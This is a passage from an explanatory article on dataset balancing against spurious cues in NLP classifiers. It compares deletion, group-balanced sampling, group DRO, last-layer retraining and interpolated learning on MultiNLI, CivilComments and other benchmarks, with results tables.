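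UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes most cues of topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score answers during language model training. In its Precise_IF subset, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical test. They point out that the search cannot distinguish between a subset with no surface cues and one with cues that such patterns cannot express.

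## What partial balancing gains

Balancing seldom removes every shortcut, but removing some may still be worth the effort. Even Schwartz and Stanovsky, the best-known critics of dataset balancing, consider it useful to that extent, and they add that filtering makes training cheaper because less data remains. The case for incomplete balancing runs as follows:

1. Some cues are much stronger or more common than others, and dataset makers can find them.
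2. Models trained on the data rely on these cues and make extra errors on cue-conflicting items.
3. Weakening the cues prevents more errors than it causes.
4. Balancing the strongest cues is therefore worthwhile even if weaker ones remain.

The evidence on negation and word overlap in NLI shows that strong cues exist and that models use them. It is less certain that balancing prevents more errors than it causes, because it can discard useful items or lead a model to rely on a different cue.

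Incomplete balancing also makes test scores easier to interpret. Suppose a rule based on one cue scores 80% on a two-label test. A model that also scores 80% may have learned only that rule. If balancing lowers the rule's score to 55%, a score of 80% can no longer come from that cue alone, even though the cue still slightly predicts the label.

### Making the groups equal

To measure errors where a cue misleads, researchers often divide the data into groups by label and by whether an item has the cue. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested simple ways of making the groups equal. For MultiNLI, the cue was the word "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the hypothesis, which gave six groups of training items:

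| Label | Without a negation word | With a negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

In MultiNLI, contradictions make up 76% of the items with a negation word and 30% of the rest. One balancing method divides the items into six groups (three labels, each with or without a negation word) and deletes items at random until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 of the 206,175 items, or 4.4%. Another method keeps all the items but samples them so that each group appears equally often during training.

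The researchers compared both methods with ordinary training and with group DRO, which keeps increasing the weight of the groups with the highest loss. They also used CivilComments, where 16.4% of comments that mention a demographic group are toxic, compared with 7.9% of other comments. The table shows BERT's worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
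|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal groups by deletion | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Equal groups by sampling | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Both balancing methods raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points on CivilComments, but by only one or two points on MultiNLI, which is little more than the variation between runs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation is too rare in MultiNLI to dominate training, so the model has to learn other features anyway, and balancing discards much of the data it needs to learn them. Still, BERT trained on less than a twentieth of the data did no worse on its weakest group. The main results do not include overall accuracy, which may well have fallen with so little training data.

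Researchers need group labels to use these methods. Idrissi and colleagues also used group labels to choose the training settings, even for ordinary training, by picking those with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the two language datasets and two image datasets, fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for ordinary training and from 78.8% to 68.4% for deletion. Using group labels to choose the settings thus improved ordinary training by 15.6 points, while deletion added only another 5.3.

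Deletion also depended less on early stopping and a strong penalty on large coefficients than group-balanced sampling did. Without them, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for deletion and by 12 points for sampling. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that importance weights lose their effect as training continues. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) shows theoretically that, for max-margin classifiers, deleting items until the groups are equal in size lowers the error on the worst group if extreme values are fairly common in the data.

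### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a way to use balanced data without deleting most of the training set. They train a network on all the unbalanced data. They then discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each label, and train a new last layer on a small set with groups of equal size.

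This can work only if the network has learned features useful for the task despite relying on the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence for this using bird pictures. In the training set, 95% of the birds appeared against a background typical of their kind, such as water birds on water. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. This was close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

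For the language datasets, the balanced set came from the validation data and contained every item in the smallest group and the same number sampled from each of the others. This process was repeated ten times, and the resulting layers were averaged. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy.

| Training method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, overall | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, overall |
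|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Last layer retrained | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

On MultiNLI, retraining raised accuracy on the worst group by almost nine points, to 74.7%, while overall accuracy fell by less than one point. Idrissi and colleagues reached 68.9% on the worst group by deleting data. The retrained model probably did better because most of its network had still learned from all the data. Its new layer also trained on validation items, which the deletion method used only to choose settings.

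Retraining the last layer requires group labels only for the small balanced set, but it cannot supply features that the network never learned. It did not achieve high accuracy in one image experiment where a simple cue always matched the label and the intended feature was much harder to learn. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

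### Correlations that serve as defaults

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that even successful balancing can do harm. Writers leave out much of what readers need to know, and readers fill the gaps with the most likely assumption. They give the example of asking who is president of the United States. In 2022, the sensible answer without further context was Joe Biden. The answer was Donald Trump if the question was about 2019, and the fictional Josiah Bartlet if it was about the first season of the television series *The West Wing*. A dataset that made these answers equally common would give a model no reason to prefer one when the context is missing. Common sense also relies on default assumptions, for example, that people are usually, but not always, happy to receive a gift.

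Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that defaults can mislead. People often mistake Istanbul for the capital of Turkey, because a country's largest city is often its capital. Defaults also go out of date, as the default about who is US president did in January 2025. The researchers would therefore teach models when a default does not apply, by adding more training texts with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor.

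"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing" also proposes letting models decline to answer or ask for more information. In one test, a RoBERTa model trained on sentiment was given a sentence in which a reviewer says that, to their great surprise, a film was different from what they had expected. The sentence does not reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, probably because of the words "great" and "surprise".

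This argument is much stronger for knowledge about the world than for annotation artifacts. A model gains nothing outside SNLI from assuming that a sentence about a cat is probably a contradiction. The argument also applies less to test sets, because a test of whether a model uses the context has to include items where the default is wrong.

Schwartz and Stanovsky criticize balancing but make an exception for social stereotypes, such as associating a profession with one gender. They consider balancing desirable here, although still limited in what it can achieve, because models that act on these stereotypes can harm people, for example in automated loan decisions. CivilComments is a similar case, since a moderation system that treats any mention of Muslims or Black people as a sign of toxicity will remove harmless comments about them.

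### When one cue replaces another

A model that stops using one cue may start using another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, studied this with artificial datasets in which they controlled every cue. In one, the model had to decide whether two sentences differed by a synonym or an antonym. For example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness". The researchers added two cues:

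- A known cue. In some pairs, they replaced "hate" with "like" if the label was entailment and with "love" if it was not.
- A hidden cue. They began some sentences with "What we think" or "What we believe". Both sentences in an entailed pair had the same opening, while those in other pairs had different ones.

They then trained BERT to avoid the known cue, for example by giving less weight to items where the cue pointed to the right label. The table shows the results of reweighting for three tasks. The cue columns show how often the model's answer agreed with the cue, where 50% means the cue had no influence. The last column shows accuracy on items with neither cue.

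| Task | Known cue, before → after | Hidden cue, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90% → 49% | 75% → 100% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 85% → 49% | 64% → 90% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 92% → 47% | 73% → 100% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Reweighting stopped BERT from using the known cue but made it rely more on the hidden one, with almost no change in accuracy. The same shift occurred in all six tasks, and again with product of experts, which trains the model together with a predictor based on the known cue so that the model gains little by learning that cue. A third method, which makes the model less confident on items where the known cue predicts the answer well, increased reliance on the hidden cue in three tasks and reduced it in the other three.

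Removing the known cue helped only on some tasks, even when there was no hidden cue to switch to. Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy at comparing two numbers from 86.7% to 95.5%, but its accuracy on the pronoun task stayed close to 50%. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that such methods can help when a model has taken a shortcut on a task it is capable of learning, but not when the task is beyond it.

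These datasets had at most two cues, and the researchers chose how well each predicted the label. The experiments therefore show that one cue can replace another, but not how often this happens with ordinary text.

### Training with the cues and testing against them

The possibility of hidden cues led Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, to propose the opposite of balancing. They argue that a balanced training set still contains subtle cues, which are harder to find and study than obvious ones. To develop models that resist cues, they would strengthen the cues in training and test on items that go against them:

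1. Use a model to divide both the training set and the test set into probable cue-aligned and cue-conflicting items.
2. Remove the cue-conflicting items from the training set and the cue-aligned items from the test set.
3. Train one model on the reduced training set and another on the full one, and compare their scores on the reduced test set.

They tried three ways of finding cue-conflicting items. The first selects items for which a model gives the correct label a low probability throughout training, and the second does the same with a partial-input model. The third groups items into ten clusters by a model's internal representations and selects those whose label is a minority in their cluster. The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy with the cluster method. WANLI is an NLI dataset designed to contain fewer cue-aligned items.

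| Dataset | Ordinary test, full training set | Cue-conflicting test, full training set | Cue-conflicting test, cue-aligned training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 90.4 | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| QQP | 92.0 | 73.5 | 31.3 |
| WANLI | 76.2 | 60.2 | 25.8 |
| Adversarial NLI | 55.4 | 44.3 | 12.3 |

Training only on cue-aligned items lowered accuracy on the cue-conflicting test by an average of 32.5 points. The average drop was 16.2 points with the partial-input method and 8.4 with the method based on training. Randomly deleting the same number of items had little effect, so the smaller training set did not cause these drops. Accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test barely changed, with models trained on cue-aligned items still scoring 88.4%.

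Some of these low scores follow from the design. QQP has two labels. Its reduced training set keeps only items with the more common label in each cluster, and its reduced test set keeps only items with the other label. A model that learns which label goes with which kind of item will therefore get most of the test wrong and can score below the 50% expected from guessing. Real training data usually contain some exceptions to such patterns, as Reif and Schwartz acknowledge.

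Putting back 20% of the cue-conflicting training items (about 4% of the full training set for MultiNLI) recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Adding more helped much less, and even putting back 70% of the cue-conflicting items did not restore the original score. These results support partial balancing.

Without any counterexamples, other remedies helped little. On MultiNLI, giving less weight to items with suspected cues raised accuracy on the cue-conflicting test only from 50.5% to 50.7%. Training only on items about which a model's confidence fluctuated raised accuracy to 51.4%.

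Reif and Schwartz want developers to use these difficult splits alongside a dataset's ordinary ones, so developers can still balance the data used to train a finished system. They do not suggest collecting biased data on purpose.

### Learning from only a few examples

Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest replacing training on large labelled datasets with few-shot learning, in which a pretrained model receives only a few examples of a task, either as training items or in its prompt. A model that never trains on half a million SNLI items has less opportunity to learn the habits of SNLI's writers. They recommend considering this where models' scores are already close to people's, and building larger test sets instead of larger training sets.

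A small random sample is more likely to exclude a rare cue than a common one. "Nobody" occurs in 0.4% of SNLI's training items, so a random set of 32 has only about a 13% chance of containing it. The four negation words that Idrissi and colleagues used occur in the hypotheses of 7.1% of MultiNLI's training items, and 76% of those items are contradictions. About 91% of random sets of 32 would contain at least one such item. In about 48% of all sets, every such item would be a contradiction, so the cue would have no exceptions within the sample. A person who chooses the examples can avoid this, but only for known cues.

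Schwartz and Stanovsky recognise that models may pick up cues from a few examples or from pretraining. They expect less of a problem when the examples appear only in the prompt, because the model's parameters do not change. But Elazar and colleagues, testing GPT-3, and Balepur and colleagues, in options-only tests, put examples in the prompt and still found signs of shortcuts. Reif and Schwartz did not test few-shot methods, but they cite work from 2021 and 2022 in which dataset biases still affected these methods. The cues remain in the test even if few-shot learning prevents a model from learning some of them.

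### Changing how the model trains

Other methods keep the dataset as it is and change the training. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025), the researchers mix the internal representations of different items:

1. Train a small model on the data. Treat the items it labels correctly as probably cue-aligned and the others as probably cue-conflicting.
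2. When the main model trains on a cue-aligned item xᵢ, choose a random cue-conflicting item xⱼ with the same label.
3. Replace the first item's representation f(xᵢ) with z = (1 − λ) f(xᵢ) + λ f(xⱼ), where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5.
4. Train the main model to predict the shared label from z.

Suppose one feature of the representation indicates the cue and is 1 for xᵢ and −1 for xⱼ. Its value in the mixture is 1 − 2λ, which averages 0.5. A feature that is 1 for both items stays 1. The method therefore halves the cue on average, which amounts to partial balancing inside the model.

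The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on ordinary test items and on out-of-distribution tests.

| Training method | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, out-of-distribution | FEVER, ordinary | FEVER, out-of-distribution | QQP, ordinary | QQP, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 90.2 | 33.8 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 87.5 | 64.1 | 89.5 | 52.9 |
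| Last layer retrained | 84.4 | 72.3 | 87.2 | 62.7 | 89.4 | 53.5 |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 87.8 | 68.7 | 89.8 | 56.9 |

Interpolated learning gave the best out-of-distribution scores and lowered scores on ordinary items by less than a point. Unlike group DRO and last-layer retraining, it needs no group labels. The gains extended to larger models of several kinds, including T5 with three billion parameters, whose accuracy on HANS rose from 78.9% to 84.5%.

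The method finds counterexamples from the small model's errors, so it may miss cues that the small model does not use. Tests such as HANS also target well-known cues. On a broader collection of tests from other sources, the average score rose less, from 69.3% to 72.4%.

The generative classifiers of Li and colleagues also work without group labels. On CivilComments, they beat an ordinary classifier on worst-group accuracy by less when it had a different architecture than when it had the same one. Balancing the two labels raised the worst-group accuracy of the classifier with the different architecture from 53.3% to 58.1%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier. The generative classifier was therefore about three points more accurate than the label-balanced one on the worst group, but about ten points less accurate overall (79.8% versus 90.1%). Li and colleagues trained all these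 models from scratch, so the scores are not comparable with those of the pretrained BERT models above.

Generative classifiers had the best worst-group or out-of-distribution accuracy on all five datasets in the study, but only one dataset, CivilComments, contained text. In experiments with artificial data, generative classifiers did worse than ordinary ones when the feature they should have used was noisy.

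### When partial balancing is worth its cost

Whether partial balancing pays off depends on how often the cue will mislead the model in use. The results of Kirichenko and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a share s of new items comes from the group on which the ordinary model does worst, and that the rest have the same mix of groups as the training data. Retraining the last layer then changes accuracy by about

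s × (gain on the worst group) − (1 − s) × (loss on the usual mix).

On MultiNLI, the gain is 8.8 points and the loss is 0.7, so retraining raises accuracy if s is above about 7%. On CivilComments, the gain is 14.5 points and the loss is 4.9, so s must be above about 25%. Retraining may still be worthwhile at a smaller s if mistakes on that group do more harm than other mistakes.

The estimate assumes that developers know the cue and have labelled enough items to measure accuracy by group. Partial balancing gives false assurance when they test only the model's reliance on the cue they balanced, because a model that has switched to another cue will pass. They are more likely to notice the switch if they also test on items from other sources and report the model's accuracy on the task, not just its reliance on that cue.
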